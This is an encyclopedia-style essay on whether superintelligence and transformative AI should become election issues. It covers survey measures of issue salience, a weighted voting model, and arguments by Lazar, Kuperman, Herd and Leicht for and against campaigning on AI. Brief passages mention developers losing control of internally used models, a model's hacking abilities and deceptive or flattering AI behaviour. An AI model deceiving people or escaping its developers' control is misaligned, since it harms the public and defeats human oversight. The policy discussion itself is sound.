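# The technological singularity and other distant transformative technology as an election issue

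## What makes a distant technology an election issue

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-improving machines make change too fast and too deep for anyone to foresee. For most of its history, the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of researchers. It becomes an election issue only if candidates take different positions on the technology that might bring it about and enough voters weigh those positions when they vote. Political scientists have studied for decades how other subjects, from defence spending to global warming, come to influence voters' choices. Whether superintelligent AI should become an election issue is a separate dispute.

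### The singularity and its neighbours

The core of the idea is a short argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in the mid-1960s. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind, and he thought such a machine more likely than not before 2000. He also welcomed the prospect, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

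In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, expected it between 2005 and 2030, and said it could result in humanity's physical extinction. For Vinge, the essential ingredient is a greater-than-human mind, which could come from AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which set the date at 2045 and predicted that people would merge with their machines. Economists use the term more narrowly. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a growth model in which AI automates the production of ideas and income per person becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.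 He doubts that such a take-off would happen without the right policies.

Two related terms are less loaded. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not a singularity follows. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Carvalho defines as AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Advocates often conflate these ideas. For example, Transpolitica's essay *Denying the Singularity*, which takes the prospect very seriously, treats "the Technological Singularity" as another name for AGI. But a voter can expect AI to remake the economy and still consider the singularity a fantasy, so a poll about one is weak evidence of opinion on the other.

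### Why it is an unusual issue

Voters often judge governments on results, but superintelligence has produced none. The nearest precedents are earlier waves of automation, and Carvalho gives reasons not to rely on them. Industrial machines took over manual tasks and people moved up to work that needed thought, but AI competes for that work too. One AI system can also do many kinds of task, and one company can sell it everywhere at once. Sceptics reply that humanity has already come through several "singularities", such as writing, printing and the steam engine. Transpolitica lists this reply as flawed, but Carvalho's own history gives it some support. On that account, the industrial revolution was itself cataclysmic, and mass politics dealt with it, after it had begun, by creating the welfare state.

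The timing is in dispute as well. Good's forecast failed. Vinge's window has four years left to run, and in January 2025 Carvalho reported expectations of AGI in under five years. "Distant" therefore describes voters' experience as much as the calendar: nobody has lived with superintelligence, and no candidate can promise that its effects will show within a term of office. (People also tend to discount later consequences, which is a separate difficulty.)

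Superintelligence also lacks a natural constituency because it would affect everyone. A factory closure, by contrast, is felt mainly in one town, whose residents will vote with it in mind.

Irreversibility may matter most. Elections work partly because voters who regret a choice can remove the government, and its successor can repeal the law. After extinction or a permanent loss of human control, no later election could undo the choice. This could be a reason to put the question to voters early, or a reason to keep it out of a process that relies on correcting mistakes. Vinge doubted that either course could matter much. He argued that even if every government feared the singularity, progress would continue, because a ban would only hand the economic and military advantage to someone else. He did accept that people could still shape the starting conditions. Anyone who wants an election to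 decide whether superintelligence arrives therefore has to show that governments could stop it. Otherwise, an election could at most influence how it arrives.

### Having an opinion, caring and voting

A poll can show that most people want strict limits on advanced AI without showing that they think about AI from one month to the next, much less that they would desert their usual party over it. Someone may hold a firm view without caring much about the issue. Even voters who care a great deal may vote on the cost of living instead if both candidates hold the same position on AI.

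Political scientists call the second and third of these "salience", but disagree on how to use the word. Most use it to mean how much weight an issue carries in a voter's political thinking and vote, as distinct from which side the voter takes. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, call that "importance" and use "salience" for the extent to which parties visibly differ on an issue. The common usage is more convenient, but their distinction is worth keeping because an issue can matter a lot to voters while the parties ignore it.

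### How surveys measure salience

The oldest measure asks people to name an issue unprompted. George Gallup developed the standard version in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" This is a severe test, because AI would score zero even if every voter ranked it second.

The score also depends on how finely the researchers sort the answers. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* found that only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents named inflation, the most common single term, in surveys between October 2023 and May 2025. Analysts who group such terms under "the economy" get far larger numbers.

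A "top two issues" question lets each person choose two issues, usually from a list, so the shares add up to nearly 200%. If everyone in a country ranked AI second, AI would score zero when people could choose only one issue and 100% when they could choose two.

Closed questions name the issue for the respondent. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked what one issue had mattered most to people's vote, giving some respondents a list of five issues and others no list. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of those given the list chose the economy, and 35% of those without it volunteered the same answer. The list had a larger effect on the issues it left out, which were named by only 8% of respondents who heard it, against 43% of those who had no list. Another kind of closed question asks how important each issue is, one at a time. This kind produces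 the highest figures, because respondents don't have to choose between issues and are reluctant to call a subject unimportant when it has been in the news, as Hanretty and colleagues point out.

Exit polls survey people who have just voted, so pollsters don't have to guess who will vote, as they do in ordinary polls. But exit polls typically offer a short list of issues, and voters can't choose one that isn't on it. Voters also answer after voting, so they may name whatever issue best justifies their choice.

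For a distant technology the time frame in the question matters at least as much as the format. In September 2009 Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 American adults one of four open questions. These are the shares whose first answer fell under each heading:

| Wording of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
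|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 people found much the same contrast, 2% against 21%. A third experiment, with 3,486 people and twelve wordings, measured the effect of each change in wording. Asking about the world instead of the country raised the share of people naming global warming or the environment by about 10 points, asking about the future instead of today raised it by 6, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" raised it by 2. Swapping "important" for "serious" made no difference.

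Depending on the wording of the question, 1% or 25% of the same public named the environment in the same month. Yeager and colleagues do not treat the traditional question as flawed, and they don't need to, because the two wordings measure different things. The long-range wording comes closer to measuring what people want governments to attend to (in the telephone survey, 76% wanted a lot or a great deal of federal effort on such future problems). It is not a forecast of votes, because the ballot does not prompt people to consider "the world in the future if nothing is done".

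The traditional question has its own bias toward current problems. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that people gave almost the same answers when asked for the most important "issue" as when asked for the most important "problem", and that both sets of answers mostly reflect how bad things currently seem. A technology whose worst effects lie ahead would therefore probably score low, even among people prepared to vote on it.

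Polling on AI has a further problem specific to the subject, because a respondent who answers "AI" may be thinking of a threatened job, an electricity bill, a data centre planned nearby, or human extinction. A pollster who groups these answers under one heading cannot tell how much of the measured salience concerns AI's present effects and how much concerns superintelligence.

### A model of the vote

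The standard way to connect salience with votes is a weighted distance model. Place the voter and each party on a scale for every issue. For each party, take its distance from the voter on each issue, square it, multiply by the weight the voter gives that issue, and add up:

loss from a party = sum over issues of (weight × squared distance)

The voter prefers the party with the smaller loss. Squaring means that one large disagreement hurts more than several small ones.

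Take two issues, the economy and AI, with weights that sum to 1. On the economy, party A stands one step from the voter and party B two steps, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. On AI, party A is three steps away and party B one, which gives 9 and 1. Call the weight on AI *w*, so that the economy has 1 − *w*. Then:

- loss from A = (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 9 = 1 + 8*w*
- loss from B = (1 − *w*) × 4 + *w* × 1 = 4 − 3*w*

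The voter switches to B when 4 − 3*w* is less than 1 + 8*w*, which happens once *w* passes 3/11, or about 0.27. AI can therefore change this person's vote without being their top issue. Just over a quarter of the total weight is enough, because the parties are further apart on AI than on the economy.

If party A copies party B's position on AI, both parties have a squared distance of 1 on that issue, the AI terms cancel, and A wins this voter at any weight short of 1. Salience therefore changes votes only where parties differ. Even a partial move helps A. If it shifts from three steps away to two, the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.5. A party that fears losing votes over AI can therefore reduce that risk by moving closer to its rival's position, without having to persuade voters of its own.

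The model assumes that voters know where the parties stand and choose the nearest one, though some scholars think people vote for whichever party is on their side of an issue. It also ignores party loyalty. If the voter has an attachment to A worth 3 points of loss, the threshold rises to 6/11. If the attachment is worth 8 or more, the threshold cannot be reached.

### Whether stated importance supplies the weights

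Asking people in surveys how much each issue matters to them has worked badly as a way to measure the weights. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) used the ratings from 0 to 100 that Americans gave nine issues in the 1980 election study. If the ratings captured real weights, a model that used them should have explained votes better than one that counted every issue equally. Instead, it explained 57% of the variation, against 58% for the equal-weight model.

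Later work with more data gives only slightly more support to the idea that voters give more weight to the issues they call important. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison ran 48 tests on US presidential election surveys from 1980 to 2008. In eight of them, closeness to a candidate on an issue mattered significantly more among people who called the issue important. Two or three such results would be expected by chance. They then asked 743 Americans to choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned traits and positions. They had collected respondents' own views about a week earlier so that respondents could not adjust them to fit the candidates. On none of the five issues did stated importance significantly increase the effect of a candidate's position. Sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chances of being chosen by about 22 percentage points.

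One explanation is that people are poor judges of what influences their vote and tend to name whatever the campaign has emphasized. Hanretty and colleagues therefore inferred how much each issue matters from the choices people made. They drew on 34 issues, asked each British respondent for a position on seven, and then offered pairs of hypothetical candidates who differed on three of those. They weighted each issue by how much a disagreement on it lowered support for a candidate. By this measure the death penalty matters a lot to British voters, although the parties do not contest it. Because the choices were hypothetical, the weights show how much an issue could affect votes if parties fought over it, not how much it does now. That is arguably the more useful measure for a subject that has rarely divided parties.

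A rise in the share of people who call AI "very important" is weak evidence that AI will change how people vote.

### Issue publics and the parties

Averages may also hide small groups of voters who care strongly about an issue. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse suggested that most citizens are indifferent to most issues, but that each issue has its own "issue public", the minority of voters who care a great deal about it. Niemi and Bartels mention a hint of this from a colleague, who did find a difference in how people voted when comparing only those at the very top of the importance scale with those well down it. *Issue Publics* (Ryan and Ehlinger, 2023) concludes from a new measure that such groups exist but are smaller and more particular than scholars had presumed. *Municipal Issue Publics* (Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux) found that 45% of respondents in a study of Canadian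 local politics could name a municipal issue they cared deeply about, but that their concerns divided into 32 separate publics, including one for snow removal.

A small issue public can decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by one point, or 10,000 votes. An issue public of 3% has 30,000 members. If a fifth of them, or 6,000 people, switch from the winner to the runner-up, the margin moves by 12,000 and the result changes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. This does not happen if the group splits evenly between the candidates, or if its members live where the race is not close. People who care intensely about one issue are also more likely to vote, give money and put pressure on representatives. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), offer this as a reason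 why gun control keeps failing in the United States despite majority support.

A party gains when voters' attention moves to an issue it owns. Issue ownership is a party's reputation as the one best able to handle an issue, as Republicans have long had on national security and Democrats on social welfare. An issue entrepreneur is a politician or party that promotes a neglected issue in the hope of gaining from it. In the model, an issue entrepreneur tries to open a gap between the parties on the issue as well as raise its weight.

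## The case for making it a voting issue

Advocates of making superintelligence a voting issue want candidates to gain or lose votes over their position on it, without asking voters to ignore other issues. In the model of the vote, this means giving that position a weight well above zero. They make independent arguments about consent, the habits of Congress, and the powers of the US president, so a reader who finds consent too demanding a standard may still care who controls the presidency when superintelligence is close.

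### Consent

The argument from legitimacy has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence would bind and endanger everyone, including people who want no part in it.
2. A decision of that kind is legitimate only if the people it affects have some control over it.
3. At present a few companies are making the decision.
4. Elections are the main means by which a whole population controls what its government permits.

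Voters should therefore choose candidates partly by what they would permit.

The second premise is a strong version of the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see. The principle applies with more force to superintelligence because nobody could opt out of living in a world with it, whereas someone turned down for a loan can try another bank.

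In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that building AGI is a choice, that a few people at very few companies are making it, and that a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life would change. Public debate had dealt with "guardrails", meaning limits on how companies build AGI. Lazar and Pascal also want a "greenlight", a prior public decision on whether to build it at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. That example shows that restraint is possible, but restraint may be harder with AGI, which promises much more money and military power.

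Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, which by their standard depends on whether the public could say no. A company that asks the public for its views still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and Lazar and Pascal expect the tens of billions of dollars invested to determine the agenda. The distinction matters because the companies now use the language of democracy too. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026, and Khan (2026) reused its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for a close reading of it.

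Their last point is that even a safe AGI could end democracy, so a vote on AGI might be one of the last that mattered. If AGI governed better than people do, there would be constant pressure to hand it more decisions, until elections no longer decided much.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Lazar and Pascal never tell readers to choose candidates by their stance on AGI, and a public could also give or refuse consent through a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Elections also bundle issues together, so a president who wins on the cost of living has not obtained consent to build superintelligence. This bundling is partly a reason for voters to give the subject more weight, since an election result is evidence about consent only if voters had the subject in mind.

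The standard also cannot be everyone's consent, because that would give each person a veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a formal study of how to derive a society's consent from that of its members, requires "sufficient" support, with a threshold that depends on the case. Even a low threshold leaves open whose support counts. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom superintelligence would affect, so a US election could supply only a small part of the consent that the principle demands, though it would involve far more people than decisions made in a few boardrooms do.

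Voters can also accept this argument and still disagree about whether to delay AI. Delay would affect everyone too, including patients who might benefit from faster medical research. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar concedes that AI may be the best hope of escaping the crises facing liberal democracies.

According to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, voters of both parties agreed in a September poll that the public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him a leading target. But the same 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so few of them seem likely to base their vote on it.

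### Whether Congress acts without pressure

Some people who worry about superintelligence want strict laws but consider electoral politics pointless. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tells them that these positions don't fit together:

1. Preventing a catastrophe requires ambitious legislation.
2. Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws unless inaction seriously threatens its members' re-election.
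3. Inaction on AI will not threaten them unless voters and campaigners make it do so.

Those who want the legislation must therefore make its absence cost seats. Kuperman supports the second premise with three examples, which vary in quality.

Marijuana is the best example. Majorities of Americans have supported legalising it since 2013, and it remains illegal under federal law. But many states have legalised it, often by ballot measure, so voters got much of what they wanted without Congress. State action is less promising for superintelligence, because a ban in one state would not stop a company from training the same model in another.

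The US embargo on Cuba dates from 1960, and a plurality of Americans have favoured ending it since 1999. Kuperman attributes its survival to legislative inertia. The usual rival explanation is that Cuban Americans in Florida, for decades a swing state, cared about the embargo far more than its opponents did. If so, Congress was responding to electoral pressure from a committed minority. That would support the link between votes and laws, but it would also suggest that campaigners need a group of voters who care strongly about the issue more than they need a majority.

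Asbestos is the weakest of the three. Kuperman concedes that there is little polling on it, so it cannot show that Congress defied public opinion. The courts also caused part of the delay. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. Congress gave the agency fuller powers in 2016, and the EPA banned chrysotile, a common form of asbestos, in 2024. This was very slow, but it did not take an election fought over asbestos. Kuperman also says many Americans believed that a ban already existed. That detail does apply to AI, because people who think a problem is solved have no reason to vote on it.

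Together the examples show that popularity isn't enough, but Kuperman doesn't compare them with popular measures that did put seats at risk, so they don't show that electoral pressure would have been enough. The examples also span decades, and a campaign about superintelligence may not have that long.

The record on AI itself is a closer test. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data that failed under the previous Democratic Senate majority despite support from both parties. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg also blame Schumer's decision to hold nine private forums instead of public hearings. The bills may also have failed because senators faced little electoral risk over AI. This explanation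 fits the timing, since McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election.

After voters turned against data centres, many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as the 2026 midterms approached, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Kuperman's argument predicts this response, although voters were reacting to a present effect of AI, not to fear of superintelligence.

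Kuperman also warns that opponents of regulation have pledged billions of dollars to US races. Spending so far is much smaller. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest networks of AI super PACs (committees that may raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates) put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries. The industry is still involved in elections, though, and it would face less opposition if its critics stayed out.

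### Whether frightened leaders would act anyway

A common reply is that AI, unlike marijuana, could kill politicians and their families, so leaders will act whatever voters think once they understand the danger. Kuperman doubts that they will understand it in time, because even leading researchers disagree about it, and politicians know less about AI, hear from the industry's lobbyists and have jobs that AI cannot legally take.

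Events in 2026 partly support each side. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) recounts how a White House order on AI and cybersecurity, which disclaimed any mandatory authority, fell through in May after a few late phone calls. President Trump signed an order in early June. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced them out of public use. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces this sequence to the April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities. No election had forced the administration to act. An advocate quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* had said in February that the politics were shifting "mostly because the capabilities are increasing".

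In September, prominent people in the AI industry warned that the technology could threaten humanity. Trump was unmoved, saying that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that he promised a week later to move faster on AI.

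So the same president acted on a danger that a model had demonstrated but dismissed one that experts predicted. If the warning signs of superintelligence are clear and survivable, leaders may well respond without pressure from voters. The case for electoral pressure is much stronger if the first unmistakable sign comes too late to act on.

### The next president and the 2028 primaries

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made the most specific proposal in August 2026. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) argues as follows:

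1. Americans already dislike AI, and job losses and incidents will make them dislike it more.
2. Caution about AI will therefore probably be part of the next presidential campaign.
3. A president who was sincerely concerned could slow development and impose safety measures, even without Congress.
4. This would improve the odds of a good outcome.
5. In the general election candidates will sound cautious by default, so the real choice comes in the primaries, and both parties' primaries are open in 2028.

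People who worry about superintelligence should therefore work now to find or persuade candidates in both parties.

The third premise looks stronger than it would have a year earlier. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July it got approval to release the model broadly. The Cato Institute (2026) concludes that the White House "essentially holds free rein" over the frontier AI industry. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which, according to Lawfare, authorises him to make companies accept contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, as the government did with copper and aluminium during the Korean War. Companies probably couldn't escape by moving abroad, because trying to leave would itself provoke drastic action, as Redwood Research argues in *Frontier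 AI companies probably can't leave the US*.

However, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system that had no basis in statute. More importantly for Herd's argument, the 2026 measures restricted the release of finished models. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so restricting releases does not by itself control the pace of development. Lost revenue might slow the company down. The allocation powers might also cover its computing hardware, but using them that way would be a far more aggressive use of the law.

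A slowdown in one country might also hand the lead to China. Herd thinks the two governments could negotiate a joint slowdown and cites a speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", but the speech is weak evidence that China would sign such an agreement.

Presidential power over AI carries its own danger. Nonzero describes a near-paradox: AI will be so dangerous that someone must control it, and whoever controls it will gain dangerous power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (Herd, 2025) left open whether government control would do more good than harm. In 2026 Herd answers that governments will notice AI's potential anyway, which makes the next president's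 character more important. This argument applies even to people who oppose a slowdown, since anyone who fears presidential control of AI also has a reason to examine the candidates.

### Whether enough primary voters care

One reader answered Herd with polling in which a third of voters named the economy as their most important issue and 7% named immigration, while AI did not register. Asked which party they agreed with on AI, 51% saw no difference or didn't care. The reader concluded that AI would not decide many primary votes. Herd conceded that he should have said the issue could become prominent enough to matter if AI keeps advancing, perhaps as suddenly as COVID did in early 2020. He added that voters' top concerns are spread across so many issues that AI could match immigration without a large share.

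The weighted distance model gives a further reason to look at primaries. In the earlier example, party loyalty raised the weight at which AI changed a voter's choice from 0.27 to about 0.55. Party loyalty has no effect in a primary, because all the candidates belong to the same party. They may also be closer together on the economy. Suppose the rivals' squared distances from the voter on the economy are 1 and 2, instead of 1 and 4, while those on AI remain 9 and 1. The voter now switches once the weight on AI passes 1/9, or 0.11. If the candidates differ on AI, a modest concern about it can therefore decide a primary vote even when it would have no effect in November.

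Timing is a harder problem. The next president takes office in January 2029, and Herd says that the most careful forecasts put much of the probability of transformative AI in that term. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left. If Hinton is right, the 2028 primaries can help only by influencing politicians who are already in office and want to run. Another of Herd's readers would rather spend the effort now on surveillance, data centres and companies' legal liability.

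### Telling conviction from rhetoric

If caution is popular, candidates have a reason to express it whether or not they mean it, and doing so requires almost nothing of them. On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders had called for regulation in response, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*. Most were Democrats, and several were possible presidential candidates.

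Herd sees empty rhetoric as a reason to focus on primaries, where campaigners have a better chance of finding a sincere candidate. But primary candidates can pretend too. Herd also suggests that politicians who profess concern, and hire staff who feel it, tend to become concerned themselves. That may be true, but he offers no evidence for it.

A candidate's record is a better guide. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one the next year, so voters can see roughly how much regulation he was willing to accept. Specific promises also help, because voters can later check whether a politician pursued them, which they can't do with a promise of "guardrails". After Coxon's resignation, for example, Representative Ro Khanna called for criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

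Voters would also have to separate a candidate's stance on superintelligence from their stance on AI in general. One of Herd's readers points out that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez dismisses AI as a bubble but proposes a moratorium on data centres, which might slow AI more than any rival's plan. Vice President JD Vance's position is less clear. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that Vance has said AI "will never replace human beings" and that the companies' calls for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". In December he warned that AI could turn Americans into wage slaves, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Вэнс*, but that warning is about work and inequality and doesn't commit him to any position on superintelligence.

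### Partisanship

People in both parties are concerned about AI, but campaigning on the issue could make it partisan. One of Herd's readers argues that it would be "extremely bad" for a presidential candidate even to mention AI safety in a speech, because the candidate would be doing it to score points against the other party. (The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues more broadly against raising the issue's salience at all.) Herd replies that opinion differs unusually little between the parties, and that campaigners can keep it that way by focusing on conservatives.

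In the autumn of 2026, the parties were still fairly even on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that few thought either party had an advantage. But the parties were already diverging. Barack Obama had urged Democrats to campaign on AI, and after the midterms Democratic strategists in Denver were claiming the issue for their party, as Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Some Republicans had broken with Trump over AI, most notably Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis.

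If AI safety advocates stayed out of elections now, the strategists would continue without them. Influence also requires some division, because an issue cannot move votes between parties that agree on it. Primaries can partly avoid this problem, since candidates within each party can disagree about superintelligence. If the cautious candidates win both nominations, the general election need not divide the parties over the issue.

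### Long shots

Kuperman's post ends by promoting a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of AI safety work. One reader could not see how he might win and offered a thought experiment. Suppose two mainstream candidates are equally likely to become president and neither would sign a treaty against superintelligence. Plan A would raise the chance that the winner signs to 10%. Plan B would leave both candidates' views unchanged but give a 1% chance of electing an outsider who certainly would sign, making it a tenth as likely as Plan A to get the treaty signed.

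Kuperman replied that campaigners can pursue both, and that mainstream politicians won't act until an outsider's campaign shows them that voters care. On the reader's numbers, if plan B also gives a mainstream winner some chance *q* of signing, its total chance of success is 0.01 + 0.99*q*, which reaches 10% when *q* is about 9%. Nearly all the value of the outsider's campaign would then come from its effect on the other candidates. Campaigners can run both plans only if the outsider's campaign leaves enough donors and volunteers for plan A.

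A losing campaign can have such an effect. Within months of losing his race, Bores launched a national organisation to shape his party's position on AI. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, quotes him as saying that even the questions people ask about AI are "up for grabs". Herd himself prefers to persuade candidates who could win. One of his readers used prediction markets to estimate a less than 20% chance that the next president would come from outside a group of 10 to 20 leading contenders, and noted that those contenders still had two years to change their minds.

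## The case for settling it outside election campaigns

Some people who want governments to control superintelligence think election campaigns are the wrong place to work out how. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects voters' attention to produce worse laws than quiet negotiation would. Others want to give long-term questions to bodies that outlast elections, such as expert offices and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens.

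### How attention could spoil a law

Leicht first made his case in September 2025, when safety organisations were starting to recruit the general public. He developed it the following April into an argument about salience in general. Put together, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* and *Seductive Salience* describe a sequence:

1. Few people will join a movement because of technical arguments about losing control of AI. To grow, it has to draw on grievances people already have, about jobs, the environment or big technology companies.
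2. Politicians do the same. When an issue is rising, they look for a way to attach it to the message they already campaign on.
3. Demand for AI laws then rises and falls with those grievances. If unemployment goes up for any reason, people will blame AI.
4. The law that results satisfies the grievance, and details that matter only for safety drop out.

Leicht thinks precision is especially important here because a law that is only roughly right can backfire. His main example is the difference between releasing a model and running it inside the company that built it. Voters know AI as a product, so a popular law would probably restrict products. But thieves can steal an unreleased model, and its developers can lose control of it while using it internally, where outsiders see less of it.

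The example also counts against Leicht. Officials imposed the June 2026 restrictions on releases because a model's hacking abilities alarmed them, and no election was involved. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht complains that the resulting system fits cyberattacks and little else. Early access to a model lets defenders repair their software, but nobody could stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that a biological model might design. He blames this on officials who were unprepared and so overreacted to the first shock. That seems right, but it means that quiet policymaking is precise only when officials have prepared, and pressure from voters might be what makes them prepare.

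The argument also holds that people join a movement for a specific demand and treat a change of demand as betrayal, while AI safety policy has to change with the technology. Leicht points out that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been defending an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see from road deaths whether they were succeeding, but there is no similar count for the risk of extinction.

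He also fears that organised support will look bought. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition seemed genuine. He argues that politicians value 5,000 activists less for their votes than for what they reveal about other people's views. For example, a senator might think constituents are equally likely to be angry about AI or indifferent to it. If angry constituents are six times as likely as indifferent ones to produce a spontaneous flood of calls, the calls raise the senator's estimate of the probability that constituents are angry from 50% to 86%. If a funded campaign could make the flood almost as likely when constituents are indifferent, with a ratio of nine to eight instead of six to one, the estimate rises only to 53%.

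This is a good reason for campaigners to be open about their funding. It is a weaker reason not to organise, because activists' own votes count no matter who recruited them, and even a small group of voters who care strongly about an issue can be larger than the margin in a close race.

### Which issues need attention

Leicht thinks some AI policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, could never pass without public pressure. Congress can agree on modest measures when few people are watching, but it won't move that much money between groups unless voters insist. He advises preparing for this by persuading politicians who will campaign on jobs anyway to ask for a higher corporate income tax, which he considers better policy than a tax on tokens, the units in which companies meter AI use.

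Attention also works well for blocking policies. The coalition against the ban on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people worried about human extinction. Its members only had to agree on opposing the ban, and they began to disagree when the question became what Congress should do instead.

He thinks rules for the most advanced models and international treaties, however, should be settled outside election campaigns. A second-best version of either could be worse than nothing, and negotiators need room to make concessions that would look bad in a campaign. He wants groups on both sides of the debate to use their political spending to keep the subject out of campaigns for a while. He thinks it is fairly easy to interest politicians in another topic before they raise this one, because they have little stake in it yet.

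The hard cases are issues that need precise policy but won't advance without public pressure. Companies that expect to defeat any regulation have no reason to negotiate. Leicht replies that populist anger is coming anyway, so companies should prefer a compromise now to a much harsher law later. His plan therefore depends on a credible threat from voters, which his allies are supposed to benefit from without helping to create. If everyone who worries about superintelligence took this advice, the anger might still come, but it would be about electricity bills, and companies could appease it with cheaper power.

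In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (January 2026), Leicht predicted a short period for serious legislation between the midterms and the start of the presidential primaries in late 2027. Politicians who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it first, because a compromise would take the issue away from them. Advocates of electoral pressure complain about legislative inertia, but more campaigning could mean that less legislation passes, at least until after the election.

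In the same essay, Leicht warns that negotiators will throw out standalone safety rules for advanced models. He suggests building the rules into laws on subjects the public cares about. A child-safety law, for example, could require tests for deceptive and flattering behaviour instead of age checks. This is hard to reconcile with his later advice to keep such rules out of public view, since few subjects attract more attention than child safety. It also implies that even well-drafted rules need public concern about another issue to get through Congress.

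### The data centre moratorium

The nearest thing to a trial of these ideas is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt work on new AI data centres across the United States. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gives three conditions for lifting the halt. National safeguards must ensure that:

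- AI is safe and effective, which includes protecting "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains;
- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. Its sponsors say it would let democracy catch up with the technology, much as proponents of the argument from consent demand.

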